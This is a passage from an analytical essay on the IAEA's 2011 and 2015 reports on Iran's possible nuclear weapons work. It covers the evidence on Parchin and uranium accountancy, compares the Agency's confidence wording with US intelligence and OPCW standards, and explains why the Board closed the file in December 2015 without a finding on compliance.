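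He makes a similar argument about removal. Workers would have had to break up the concrete, cut the steel into pieces and carry the debris away in convoys of trucks. Nobody has reported seeing this on satellite images, and the building is still standing. He also doubts the purpose, arguing that Iran had no need to contain small tests with uranium at a remote military site and that tests of the explosives alone would use no uranium.

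The Agency never answered Kelley directly, and the new satellite images are the closest it came to a reply. They are only partial evidence against his claim that the chamber had never existed. The Agency did not publish the images, although one source was commercial, and Kelley asked why it could not at least give the date and the vendor. The Agency wrote of "indications" of a cylinder and did not say whether the images showed the concrete block.

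Without the concrete block, Iran could have installed and removed the object much more easily, and most of Kelley's engineering objections would no longer hold. But the object would match Danilenko's design less closely, and that match was the Agency's main published reason for thinking it was an explosives chamber. The evidence for a large cylinder at Parchin in 2000 is therefore stronger than the evidence that Iran used it to test parts of a weapon.

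Kelley's point about containment is weaker, because a state trying to hide its tests might well pay for a vessel that a state testing openly would consider a waste.

Kelley also asks why the Agency never went to Marivan, which it had linked to Iran's large explosives experiment of 2003. Nobody had alleged that there was a chamber there. Iran offered a visit, but the Agency declined because it wanted to see other places first, including Parchin. Kelley takes this as a sign that it had little confidence in its information. In 2011 the Agency had placed the experiment "in the region of" Marivan, a town near the Iraqi border. In 2015 it wrote that the experiment had taken place at "a location called 'Marivan'". If the name belonged to a test site somewhere else, a trip to the town would have been useless. The Agency did not explain the correction, and an error about the location is a reason for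 some caution about the rest of the 2011 report.

### The uranium at the Tehran laboratory

In nuclear material accountancy, the operator of a site declares how much material it holds, and inspectors compare that figure with their own measurements. A difference may mean that somebody has removed material, that the records are wrong or that the measurements are imprecise. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a difference measurement error alone could produce.

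In August 2011 the Agency audited the uranium at the Jabr Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Research Laboratory in Tehran. From 1995 Iran had run experiments there to turn a uranium compound into metal, and it had kept the metal and the waste. The inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared, a gap of about 7 per cent.

The gap drew attention because member states had told the Agency that the AMAD Plan had kilogram quantities of natural uranium metal available, though it had not used them. Natural uranium is unenriched and cannot form the core of a weapon, but engineers can use it in experiments. Iran sent the Agency more information in November 2011. In 2014 the Agency re-evaluated the figures and judged that the gap was within the uncertainties of accountancy and measurement.

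Kelley attributes the uranium discrepancy to a mistake by the Agency. He says that the Agency had changed the way it measured mixed waste in drums, and that nothing could be missing because the material had been under seal for years. He accuses the Agency of failing to report the seal in 2011, but a footnote in that year's report dates the seal to 2003. He also points out that the Agency's threshold for concern about natural uranium is 10,000 kilograms. That threshold is useful for judging whether a state has diverted enough to make a weapon after enrichment. A laboratory experiment needs far less, so the threshold is the wrong test for the claim that the AMAD Plan had a few kilograms.

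The seal makes removal after 2003 very unlikely, but it does not rule out earlier removal. If somebody had taken metal before the inspectors sealed the rest, and Iran had then declared the original total, the inspectors would have found the same gap in 2011. According to member states, the AMAD Plan was active in those earlier years.

### What measurement uncertainty leaves open

The Agency did not publish the size of the uncertainty. Suppose, again for illustration, that the typical error in such a comparison (one standard deviation) is 10 kilograms, and that inspectors treat a gap as significant only if it exceeds 20. A gap of 19.8 kilograms would then not count as significant, but on the measurement alone, a true loss of almost 40 kilograms would explain it as well as no loss at all.

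Small losses would usually escape notice. With the same error, inspectors would see a significant gap about 7 per cent of the time if 5 kilograms were missing, compared with about 2 per cent if nothing were. They would almost certainly detect a loss of 100 kilograms. A finding that a gap is "within the uncertainties" therefore limits how much could be missing, but does not show that nothing is.

In December 2015 the Agency applied this reasoning to the AMAD Plan as a whole, assessing that any nuclear material the plan may have had would have been within the uncertainties of nuclear material accounting. That rules out a large quantity taken from Iran's declared stocks, but is compatible with the kilograms of metal that member states had reported. The Agency also described the laboratory gap as "several kilogrammes", without explaining why this was smaller than its earlier figure. Its inspectors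 returned to the question after 2015.

Accountancy also covers only recorded material, so uranium from a mine that Iran kept outside its declared programme would not appear as a discrepancy. The Agency therefore had to examine the Gchine mine separately, since it had information that the mine might have supplied undeclared work between 2000 and 2003. Iran had declared the mine in April 2004, and it gave inspectors managed access in 2014.

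The Agency found the activities at the Gchine mine consistent with Iran's declarations. It also assessed that Iran could not have produced a substantial amount of uranium there before 2006, at least two years after the AMAD Plan had reportedly stopped. This assessment is firmer than the laboratory finding because it depends on what the mine could produce, not on a small difference between two uncertain totals. It does not rule out production of small amounts, and it applies only to Gchine.

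## How the two reports expressed confidence

The Agency's findings on Iran range from what its inspectors saw to what unnamed governments told it, and readers have to infer the source from the wording. The Agency did not define the terms it used to express confidence in 2011 or 2015, and attached no probabilities to them. It used a graded scale only once, in the 2011 chart of missile payloads, and that scale did not measure how far it trusted the documents.

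### The phrases and the evidence behind them

The Agency did not rank its phrases. The order below, with positive findings first and negative ones after, is inferred from the evidence that accompanies each phrase. The numbers refer to paragraphs in the Agency's reports.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What the Agency applied it to | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "has verified" | 2015: 71, 72, 82 | Two workshops named in the missile papers exist | Staff visited both |
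| "has established" | 2015: 57 | The Parchin building held no cylinder on 20 September 2015 | Amano and his deputy went inside |
| "assesses that" | 2015: 24, 32, 40, 46, 57, 62, 84, 85, 87 | Many findings, including that Iran modelled a nuclear device | The Agency's analysis of everything it had |
| "strong indications" | 2011 Annex: 44 | A foreign expert's work helped Iran develop its explosives system | His publications, a meeting with him, and a member state's information |
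| "information indicates" | 2011: 43, 45, 53 | Iran carried out weapons-relevant work, in a structured programme until the end of 2003 | The whole file, much of it from other governments |
| "does not support" | 2015: 57, 80 | Iran's account of the Parchin building | Samples and satellite images |
| "no indications" | 2015: 35, 78 | Work directly traceable to the uranium metal document | The Agency found none |
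| "no credible indications" | 2015: 85, 87, 88 | Weapons-relevant work after 2009; diversion of nuclear material | The Agency did not specify |
| "has not received additional information" | 2015: 28, 68, 75 | Procurement, test preparation and the firing system | Nothing new since 2011 |

The two strongest verbs mostly mark minor things that Agency staff saw for themselves. Even "verified" has no fixed meaning. In 2011 the IAEA used it for the foreign expert's stay in Iran, which its staff had confirmed but not witnessed. In 2015 the IAEA wrote that videos and visits had verified that the workshops were those in the documents, but in the next paragraph it claimed to have verified only two of the three, presumably because Iran had filmed the third from outside.

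The Agency used "assesses that" for the widest range of statements. It applied the phrase both to the statement that Iran's detonators had characteristics relevant to a nuclear device, which hardly anyone would dispute, and to the statement that Iran had modelled such a device, which Iran denied outright. A reader can infer that the Agency stood behind both judgements, but not whether it thought the second was 60 or 95 per cent likely.

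In 2011 the Agency mostly vouched for its information rather than for claims about Iran. It found the information "overall, credible" and wrote that "the information indicates" certain activities. In 2015 it vouched for some of the claims directly. This was a firmer position, but it is easy to miss because the Agency softened other words at the same time.

In 2011, for example, the Agency reported "strong indications" that the foreign expert's work had assisted Iran. In the final assessment, it reported information that Iran "could have benefitted" from him. The Agency was describing the same 2011 evidence both times and did not explain why its wording had become weaker.

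The final assessment records that the Agency had found the 2011 information credible, but the Agency neither repeated nor withdrew that judgement. In its own 2015 findings, it used the word "credible" only when saying that it had no credible evidence.

"Does not support" can mean either that the evidence contradicts Iran's account or that it merely fails to confirm it. At Parchin the phrase covered both, because the satellite images contradicted Iran's account and the samples failed to confirm it.

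The Agency's negative phrases also differ in meaning. "No indications" suggests that it looked and found nothing. "No credible indications" may mean that it received some reports and discounted them. "Has not received additional information" leaves the 2011 evidence unchanged, so it is not a finding.

### Key sentences, word by word

In 2011 the Agency reported information from member states that a programme structure had managed the work in all eleven of the other areas, at least for a significant period. Its 2015 finding was narrower, saying that Iran had a structure "suitable for the coordination" of "a range of activities" relevant to weapons, without listing those activities.

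The Agency described "a structured programme" in 2011 and "a coordinated effort" in its overall assessment in 2015. Iran had meanwhile denied ever having a coordinated weapons programme. The new wording kept the claim of coordination but avoided the word "programme", which Iran had rejected. This narrowed the open disagreement, though the Agency may not have intended that.

The overall assessment also left out who did the work. It said the activities "were conducted in Iran", whereas in 2011 the Agency had written that "Iran has carried out" them. The passive wording could describe either a government programme or researchers acting without orders from the top. The Agency did name Iran as responsible in its finding on computer modelling, so it could evidently attribute the work when it chose to.

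The phrase "relevant to" appears in nearly every finding and describes what a technology can be used for. A fast detonator is relevant to a nuclear device whether a weapons engineer or an oil company owns it, so the statement that Iran developed relevant technology is true on both Iran's account and its accusers'. The Agency used stronger language in 2011, when it called the missile project "highly relevant to a nuclear weapon programme" and listed work on "an indigenous design of a nuclear weapon" among Iran's activities. The word "weapon" does not appear in the overall assessment or the summary of 2015.

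The most important sentence for judging the danger is the Agency's assessment that Iran's activities "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and "the acquisition of certain relevant ...". The word "feasibility" suggests that Iran may have been considering a weapon. The second phrase raises the limit considerably, since a state that acquires a capability has done more than study it. "Certain" leaves open which capabilities the Agency meant.

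Member states had reported a large explosives experiment in 2003 and mock-up parts for a missile payload. The Agency may have counted these as capabilities or doubted the reports, and its wording is consistent with either.

The assessment that the work stopped at a certain stage is also firmer than the evidence allows. To know this, inspectors need a good view of the places where the next stage would have happened. Parchin was the obvious candidate, and the Agency wrote on the same page that Iran's alterations there had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify. A statement that the Agency had no indications that the work advanced further would have matched what it knew.

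### From "may still be ongoing" to "no credible indications"

In 2011 the Agency reported indications that some weapons-relevant activities had continued after 2003 and that some "may still be ongoing". In 2015 it wrote that it had "no credible indications" of such activities after 2009. The later statement replaced the earlier one, but the Agency did not explain what had changed. It might have learned that the suspected work had ended, or it might have received no report it trusted for six years.

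Both phrases describe the Agency's information, not what Iran was doing. A lack of information is evidence of inactivity only to the extent that the Agency would have noticed activity. The Agency had admitted in 2011 that it understood the years after 2003 less well than those before. The work that it dated to the later period consisted largely of calculations, which need a computer and a few specialists and leave no material to sample.

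The Agency's evidence ends in 2009. Its modelling finding ends in that year, as does a member state's report about a project on how certain materials behave under extreme conditions. Iran may have stopped the work then, but the Agency may equally have stopped receiving information. An informant can change jobs, and copied files cover only the period before they were copied.

The lack of evidence that Iran was still at work is nonetheless informative. Governments kept sending the Agency information between 2011 and 2015, and several had strong reasons to pass on any sign of continuing work. One of them would probably have noticed a large programme, but they could all easily have missed a few people continuing their calculations.

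The same caution applies to the Agency's finding of no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with the possible military dimensions. Only the Agency's separate finding on measurement uncertainty indicates how much material inspectors could have missed.

### What the overall assessment leaves out

The Agency said its overall assessment was based on its analysis of all twelve areas, but the assessment included conclusions on only ten, leaving out procurement and the neutron initiator.

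The omission of procurement from the overall assessment looks like an oversight. The Agency wrote in the detailed section that it had received no additional information on procurement, but it wrote the same about test preparation and the firing system, which the overall assessment does cover. It also knew of no relevant purchasing attempts after 2007, which was worth including.

The initiator is a more serious gap, because the Agency had reached no conclusion on it in the detailed section either. The Agency may have dropped the matter, kept its 2011 concern unchanged, or failed to agree on a sentence. Amano's summary to the Board was shorter still. According to the IAEA, he repeated the main findings on coordination, how far the work had advanced, the period after 2009, and diversion.

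### The American estimate of the same halt

Eight years earlier, US intelligence agencies had judged much of the same history and explained their terms. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, describes how the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint judgements, produced its November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. The Council had reformed its methods after a 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons that a presidential commission later called "dead wrong" in almost all its judgements. Reviewers now had to assess the sources formally. The drafters worried that the new intelligence might be Iranian disinformation, so they added an annex with other explanations for it.

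*Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate, distinguished likelihood from confidence, which the IAEA did not. Likelihood is how probable an event is, on a scale of words from "remote" to "almost certainly". Confidence is how good the basis for the judgement is. High confidence generally requires high-quality information or a question that permits a solid answer. Moderate confidence means credible sources without enough corroboration, and low confidence means questionable or fragmentary information. The Estimate warned that even a high-confidence judgement could be wrong. It expressed "low confidence", for example, that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material, meaning that the import was judged more likely than not, but on a poor basis.

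In the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 and that the halt had lasted at least several years. They had only moderate confidence that the programme had not restarted by mid-2007. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council recorded only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. The IAEA published no dissent in either of its two reports, though its staff had disagreed over the intelligence documents.

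The Americans were also far more direct about purpose, assessing with high confidence that until the halt, Iranian military bodies had been "working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons". The IAEA attributed the account of the halt to member states and never adopted it as its own finding.

The 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate judged with moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme by mid-2007, and it defined that programme to include weapon design. That judgement is in tension with the IAEA's 2015 assessment that Iran had modelled a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009. The explicit grade helps readers compare the two conclusions because it shows that the US agencies thought theirs could change.

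Confidence grades also let outsiders check how well an agency's judgements hold up, which the ungraded phrase "assesses that" does not. As the Carnegie Endowment (2007) pointed out, the agencies had judged with "high confidence" in their 2005 estimate that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they no longer claimed to know whether it intended to. The change is embarrassing for them, and useful to anyone deciding how much weight to give their next high-confidence judgement.

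The careful language did not prevent a political uproar, in which the opening clause, on the halt, overshadowed the rest. A footnote excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, the main target of US policy, and the second half of the opening sentence warned that Iran was keeping the option of a weapon open. President George W. Bush called the opening "eye-popping" and found that other governments' support for new sanctions faded, while Iran's president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declared a "great victory". *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008), by an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the conclusion a "stunning bombshell".

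World Nuclear News' *Iranian weapons programme halted since 2003* used the words "also confident" to report the estimate's judgement that Iran had not restarted the work, although that judgement was made with only moderate confidence. Treverton concludes that the estimate should have opened with a warning about what it did not cover. It was written for senior officials who knew the subject, and Bush did not decide to publish it until it was finished.

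Critics also asked how soon US agencies would notice a restart when they had taken four years to notice the halt. The Council itself was unsure it would notice a restart quickly. The IAEA, which had far fewer means of collecting intelligence, gave no such warning when it reported no credible indications of weapons-related activity after 2009.

### "Reasonable grounds" in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, has a team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The team uses a single threshold, "reasonable grounds", which the OPCW (2020) defined in the team's first report, on three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. The team names a perpetrator only if it has enough reliable information, consistent with the rest of the evidence, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that the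 suspected person or body was involved.

The team considers this akin to "reasonable suspicion". The International Criminal Court uses a similar test to issue arrest warrants, well before any conviction. The OPCW (2026) applied the standard again in its fifth report, concluding there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. It listed its evidence, including 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples.

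Like the IAEA's Secretariat, the OPCW team leaves judgements on compliance to others. It states at the start of its reports that its task is to establish facts and that it cannot make final findings of non-compliance. But it does name the party responsible, which the IAEA avoided doing in its overall assessment.

A single threshold conveys less than a scale because, once the team has reached it, the phrase does not show whether the evidence was barely sufficient or overwhelming. Readers have to find that in the analysis. Applied to Iran, the standard would probably have supported the finding on modelling, since the Agency was willing to assert it and name Iran. It would also have required the Agency to decide whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that Iran had tested weapon components at Parchin. The Agency rejected Iran's explanation of the building but did not conclude whether such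 tests had taken place there.

The standard has not prevented overstatement either. The headline of the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* presented reasonable belief as confirmation. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* described the finding as the first formal charge of its kind against a member state. The OPCW partly invited this reading by explaining in its definition that an objective observer would conclude "that a violation was committed", although the team disclaims any final ruling on violations.

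### Opposite readings of the same sentences

The IAEA's undefined terms left much more room for such readings. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. agency alleges suspicious activities in Iran nuclear program* collected reactions on the day of the 2011 report. A senior Obama administration official described Iran's weapons activity since 2003 as "relatively uncoordinated and sporadic". Senator Mark Kirk, a Republican who wanted tougher sanctions, said the United Nations now clearly stated that Iran was "designing and moving towards building nuclear weapons". Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's foreign minister, said there was "no serious proof" that Iran was going to create a warhead.

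Each man's statement had some support in the text. The bullet point on an indigenous weapon design supported Kirk's, but he put it in the present tense. The Agency had placed the structured programme before the end of 2003 and had said only that some later work "may" still be going on. The American official described the later work more accurately, though activity can look sporadic when the Agency has only scattered information about it. Salehi denied a claim about Iran's future that the Agency had not made.

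The American estimate defined "may" as meaning that the likelihood could not be judged, usually because information was missing or sketchy. The IAEA's "may still be ongoing" probably meant much the same, but the Agency did not define it. Readers could therefore take the phrase as an accusation or as an admission that the Agency had no case, depending on their view of Iran.

Reactions to the 2015 report were similarly split. Tasnim's *IAEA Releases Report on PMD in Iran’s Nuclear Program* opened by announcing that the Agency had confirmed it had no credible indications of suspicious work. The opening left out the words "after 2009", but the article later quoted the full passage, including the finding of a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. Chin and Lincy, writing from Washington, thought the Agency had left most of its questions unanswered. The phrase "has not received additional information"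 supports both reactions, because it means the Agency had found nothing new against Iran but had also resolved nothing.

### Would clearer grades have been better?

There is a reasonable case for the Agency's vagueness. Its inspectors have to return to the country it reports on, and a government accused with high confidence may refuse them access. The Agency also reports to 35 governments with opposed interests, and wording that all of them can accept may be more useful than a precise statement that half of them reject. Grades could expose sources too, because a low grade on one area tells the suspect state which informants its accusers doubt. Careful grading also doesn't prevent a single sentence from being taken out of context, as the American experience showed.

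These reasons justify restraint about Iran's purposes and legal guilt better than they justify restraint about the quality of the evidence. The Agency could have kept "relevant to" and still stated, for each area, how good its information was. For example, it could have written: "The Agency judges with moderate confidence that the work did not go beyond studies, because it could not verify what happened at Parchin." The confidence level in this example is invented, but it shows how little the Agency would have had to add. Much of what this would have revealed to Iran was already public, since the Agency had noted in 2011 which claims rested on information from one member state and which on information from several.

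The Agency's vague wording did not prevent misreading either, since Tasnim and Kirk both found sentences that suited them. Readers who doubt the World Nuclear News version can check the American estimate and find its confidence given as "moderate", but they have no way to look up how sure the Agency was that Iran's work had stopped at feasibility studies.

Treverton reports that Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, later suggested another improvement. Analysts might draw everything a government wants to know as slices of a pie, sized by importance, and show how much they know about each. For Iran, this would have separated very important questions, such as whether anyone was still designing a weapon, from minor ones, such as whether two workshops exist, which was the point the Agency was most certain about.

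Amano told the Board that his assessment was "factual, technically sound and balanced", and that he had set out its methodology. In the two-paragraph methodology section, the Agency did not explain what it meant by "assesses".

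## Why the file was closed without a finding on compliance

Thirteen days after Amano issued the final assessment, the Board of Governors met to decide how to respond. The Board could have found Iran in non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute, as it had in 2005, or declared that Iran had answered the charges, but it did neither.

### The resolution of 15 December 2015

The six powers that had negotiated the JCPOA submitted the draft resolution, and the Board adopted the resolution by consensus. The final text, in the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), is mostly about the nuclear deal, and only two of its fourteen operative paragraphs deal directly with the suspected weapons work.

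In paragraph 8 the Board "notes" Amano's report, which does little more than acknowledge it. By contrast, it "welcomes" Iran's promises under the JCPOA and "supports" the Secretariat's new monitoring tasks. In paragraph 9 the Board notes that Iran and the Agency carried out the Road-map activities on schedule, and adds that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". On that wording, the Board closed the matter because the meetings, visits and submissions had taken place on time, whatever they had revealed. The Road-map was meant to lead to the "resolution" of all outstanding issues, but the Board did not say that they had been resolved.

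The Board also agreed to terminate the provisions of twelve earlier resolutions on Iran, adopted between September 2003 and September 2012, including the non-compliance finding of 2005 and the referral to the Security Council in 2006. The termination would take effect only when the Director General reported that Iran had taken a list of physical steps under the JCPOA. He reported this on 16 January 2016 in the IAEA's *January 2016 Board Report* (2016), which also ended the limits the Board had placed on technical aid to Iran.

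The Board did not say that its 2005 finding had been wrong. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, nevertheless announced that the resolution had "officially nullified" the twelve earlier ones, according to Radio Zamaneh. Those resolutions were still in force. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said more accurately the next day that their cancellation depended on Iran meeting its obligations.

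The Board then replaced its agenda item on Iran's safeguards with one on monitoring the JCPOA. It would keep the new item for ten years, or until the Agency reached the "broader conclusion", its term for a finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. It also asked the Director General to report at any time if he had "reasonable grounds" for concern. The Board therefore kept its power to judge Iran's compliance, and it made a new non-compliance finding in June 2025.

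In its resolution, the Board did not say whether Iran's past work had broken its safeguards agreement, the NPT or the Security Council's resolutions. Nor did it mention Article XII.C, the alterations at Parchin or the questions that Iran had refused to answer. It did reaffirm that all parties to the NPT must comply fully with the treaty.

### The Director General reports and the Board judges

One explanation for the lack of a finding is the division of authority between the Board and the Director General. Hibbs and Persbo (2014), in *Handling Iran's Weaponization File*, cite Article VI.F of the Statute, which gives the Board the authority to carry out the Agency's functions, and Article VII.B, which makes the Director General the Agency's chief administrative officer, working under rules that the Board adopts. The Road-map followed this division by having Amano deliver his assessment "for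 action by the Board of Governors".

This explains why Amano gave no verdict, but not why the Board gave none. His report did not invoke Article XII.C, which made it easier for governments to avoid the question. But under the same division of work, the Board had found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 without needing the Secretariat to use that word.

A finding would also have had consequences that few governments wanted. Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, argued in a 2012 debate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. According to Ford (2012) in *IAEA Legal Standards*, the Board ignored this duty for nearly two years to protect Iran from sanctions. In December 2015 a finding would have raised the question of whether to send Iran back to the Council, five months after the Council had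 endorsed the JCPOA. The UN Security Council's *Notes by the President of the Security Council for 2015* (2015) record that the Council received the assessment and the resolution that week, but only as documents for circulation.

The Agency had closed files with unresolved questions before. Hibbs and Persbo describe two cases without naming the states. In one, nobody could adequately explain the leftover uranium from an enrichment plant, so the Agency could not determine how much enriched uranium the plant had made. In the other, a state had failed to declare that it had produced significant quantities of plutonium, and it withheld key data about past weapons-related work. Both times the Secretariat and member states accepted the uncertainty. Hibbs and Persbo call these "clearly political decisions", but add that the states' cooperation throughout the investigations counted in their favour.

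Iran's record was worse. The Agency had not been satisfied with Iran's cooperation when Hibbs and Persbo wrote in January 2014. Iran then met every deadline in the Road-map but refused to discuss some of the most important subjects. The two earlier cases show that the Agency can accept gaps in its knowledge, but they are weaker precedents when the state has helped to create those gaps during the inquiry.

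### Whether the agreement covers research without uranium

Another explanation is that there may have been no legal breach for the Board to find. If a safeguards agreement covers only nuclear material, weapons research that uses none cannot breach it.

On the day the assessment came out, Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argued in Arms Control Law's *IAEA PMD REPORT OUT. Official Copy and Initial Legal Observations* (2015) that the Agency had "in effect" determined that Iran had not violated its safeguards obligations. Iran's agreement provides for safeguards "for the exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and the Agency had found no credible indications of diversion. Joyner also concluded that diversion was the only subject the Agency had authority to investigate.

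In the 2012 debate he had gone further, arguing that the only lawful test was whether Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, and that the Agency had therefore exceeded its powers by publishing the 2011 Annex at all. In Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), he also denied that Board decisions are an authority on the Agency's legal mandate. In a later round of the debate, which Ford reproduced, he argued that one international organisation cannot enlarge another's authority "by fiat", which would mean that the Security Council could not give the Agency new powers.

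Ford replied that the safeguards agreement obliges the Agency to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities, which it cannot do without asking whether some of the material is undeclared. Andreas Persbo, a verification specialist who also took part, borrowed former Director General Hans Blix's comparison of the Agency to a tax inspector, who checks that the income on a return is correct and may also check that nothing is missing. Persbo added that the agreement covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not prove that missing uranium went into a bomb. He thought the Agency could look into weapons work because such work can indicate that a state is misusing nuclear material.

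Ford and Persbo make the stronger case about what the Agency may investigate. A state that hides uranium will leave it out of its declaration, so inspectors who check only the declaration will miss it. This happened in Iraq, where the Agency accounted for material at declared sites but failed to detect most of a secret weapons programme. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Additional Protocol as the centrepiece of the Agency's subsequent shift towards relying less on routine accounting of what states declared. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) also describes agreements like Iran's as empowering the Agency to detect undeclared activities.

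But their argument treats weapons research as a clue to a possible breach rather than a breach in itself. On Persbo's account, inspectors who learn that engineers have modelled a bomb on a computer should ask whether the state has hidden uranium to go with it. If they find none, the modelling has not broken any rule about nuclear material. Hibbs and Persbo wrote that experts disagreed over whether even the Additional Protocol extended the Agency's authority to weaponization. They recalled that Mohamed ElBaradei, Amano's predecessor, said in 2005 that the Agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". Some experts wanted to leave such inquiries to the five nuclear-weapon states, to avoid spreading knowledge of how weapons work.

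The law therefore made it hard for the Board to base a finding on the research itself. Joyner's conclusion is still too strong. "No credible indications" of diversion is not a determination that there was none, especially when the Agency had said that small quantities could fall within its measurement uncertainties. A state can also breach its safeguards agreement without diverting anything, as Iran had by failing to declare material and facilities before 2003. According to the University of Alabama School of Law's *Professor Joyner Provides Insight On IAEA Report*, Joyner had said that to end the matter the Agency need only conclude that it had insufficient evidence of a weapons programme. Amano did not do this either, since he reported a coordinated effort.

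The Board also had a possible ground for criticising Iran that did not depend on the scope of the safeguards agreement. As the IAEA recalled in its final assessment, the Security Council had made the Board's demands binding on Iran and required it to cooperate fully on possible military dimensions. The Council could impose these duties even if it could not give the Agency new powers. Iran had then declined to clarify its explosives research and had altered the Parchin site. The Board could have recorded that Iran had not cooperated as the Council required, and left the Council to decide how to respond.

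The United States had once taken that view. Hibbs and Persbo report that in March 2011 it accused Iran before the Board of "serious non-compliance with its obligations" on six grounds, including its refusal to cooperate on possible military dimensions. In December 2015 it helped sponsor the resolution that closed the file with some of the same questions unanswered. Iran had cooperated more by then, which accounts for part of the change, but the rest is hard to explain without the nuclear deal.

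### What counts as manufacture

Compliance with the NPT is a separate question, because Iran's promise in Article II not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons applies whether or not nuclear material is involved. Joyner argued that none of the activities the Agency had assessed amounted to manufacturing or acquiring a weapon, and that the Agency had thereby given its opinion that Iran had not violated Article II. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the Agency had no authority over weaponization, since without that authority it could neither clear Iran nor find it in violation. The Agency did not interpret Article II, and Persbo had written in 2012 that nobody had established whether Iran was complying with the treaty.

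A reader of Joyner's post asked him how manufacture is defined, whether coordinated feasibility studies could count towards it, and whether intent matters. Joyner answered that he was covering these points in a book, and that "relevant to" is not a legal term. Another reader compared Iran to a conglomerate that buys companies with expertise in a new market but has not yet entered it. The comparison works for detonators and cameras, which have other uses, but less well for the computer modelling, because the engineers would already have been working on the product itself.

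The broader reading of Article II dates from 1968, the treaty's first year, when William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that manufacture would include building a prototype and producing components that could only be relevant to a nuclear explosive device. By that test, computer calculations alone would probably not count, but purpose-made weapon components might. The Agency reported in 2011 that Iran had made simulated components, but did not say in 2015 whether it still believed this. The final assessment therefore did not contain enough information to determine whether Iran had breached Article II, even on the broader reading.

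The JCPOA offers some indirect support for the narrower reading. In paragraph 16, Iran promised not to engage in activities, "including at the R&D level", that could contribute to developing a nuclear explosive device. The six powers would have had less need for this promise if Article II plainly covered research. But governments often repeat existing duties in new agreements, and the parties wrote that nothing in the JCPOA set a precedent for obligations under the NPT. The day after the vote, Ali Larijani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, treated the narrower reading as settled. He remarked that the Agency had said Iran had done some research, and that such research was "the right of all IAEA members".

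### The bargain in the JCPOA

The political explanation is the best documented, because the parties wrote it down before the Agency had reached its conclusions. Under paragraph 14 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), agreed between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (six powers and the European Union), the six powers would submit a resolution to the Board "with a view to closing the issue" once Iran had completed the Road-map activities and Amano had delivered his assessment. The parties agreed to this on 14 July, a month before Iran sent its written explanations. The plan was "without prejudice to the competence of the Board", so the other members remained formally free to refuse.

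Neither the JCPOA's main text nor the Road-map set a standard that the findings had to meet. Iran had to take part in the process, but no particular answer, or failure to answer, would have prevented closure. In practice, a major discovery, such as hidden enriched uranium, presumably would have.

The formal link between the Road-map and sanctions relief in the JCPOA is looser than a condition, though it is often described as one. The deal's *Annex V* lists what Iran had to do before the sanctions ended, covering the Arak reactor, enrichment capacity, uranium stocks, centrifuge manufacture and new monitoring arrangements. The list does not include the Road-map, which appears among the earlier steps due at Adoption Day, when the deal took effect in October 2015. Chin and Lincy wrote that the Agency's conclusions were "not directly linked" to the deal, and Bipartisan Policy Center's *IAEA Report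 Reveals Iran Obeys Letter of Deal, Not Spirit* called the issue's exact status "murky at best". According to The Iran Primer's *Iran and UN Watchdog Agree on Roadmap*, diplomats had indicated only that the Agency's report would come before sanctions relief.

Iran had warned that it would not carry out key parts of the deal unless the Board closed the investigation, according to AFP's *UN watchdog decides to close Iran nuclear bomb probe* (2015). In practice, Iran made its nuclear cutbacks depend on closure more clearly than the six powers had made sanctions relief depend on Iran's answers to the investigation.

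The JCPOA cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Board had the 2011 Annex for more than three and a half years before the deal was agreed. In that time it expressed concern and demanded cooperation but made no new finding of non-compliance. Russia had strongly objected to Amano's decision to publish the allegations. Divisions on the Board, contested intelligence and doubtful legal grounds had already made a verdict unlikely. The Board had been avoiding one before the six powers agreed, as part of the JCPOA, not to seek it.

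### "We know what they did"

The US government defended this approach by saying it already knew about Iran's past. On 16 June 2015, a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether concerns about military dimensions had to be fully resolved before sanctions were eased. According to Iran Watch's *Secretary Kerry Discusses Resolution of "Possible Military Dimensions" of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2015), he replied that the United States was "not fixated" on Iran accounting for what it had done at one time or another. "We know what they did," he said, and claimed "absolute knowledge" of certain military activities.

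Critics attacked those sentences. Jeffrey, a former US ambassador to Iraq, thought the administration was backing away from a full accounting and that this would leave ample room for clandestine research. But Kerry, though willing to forgo a confession about the past, had gone on to say that the United States had to know that the activities had stopped, and that significant sanctions relief would require "those answers".

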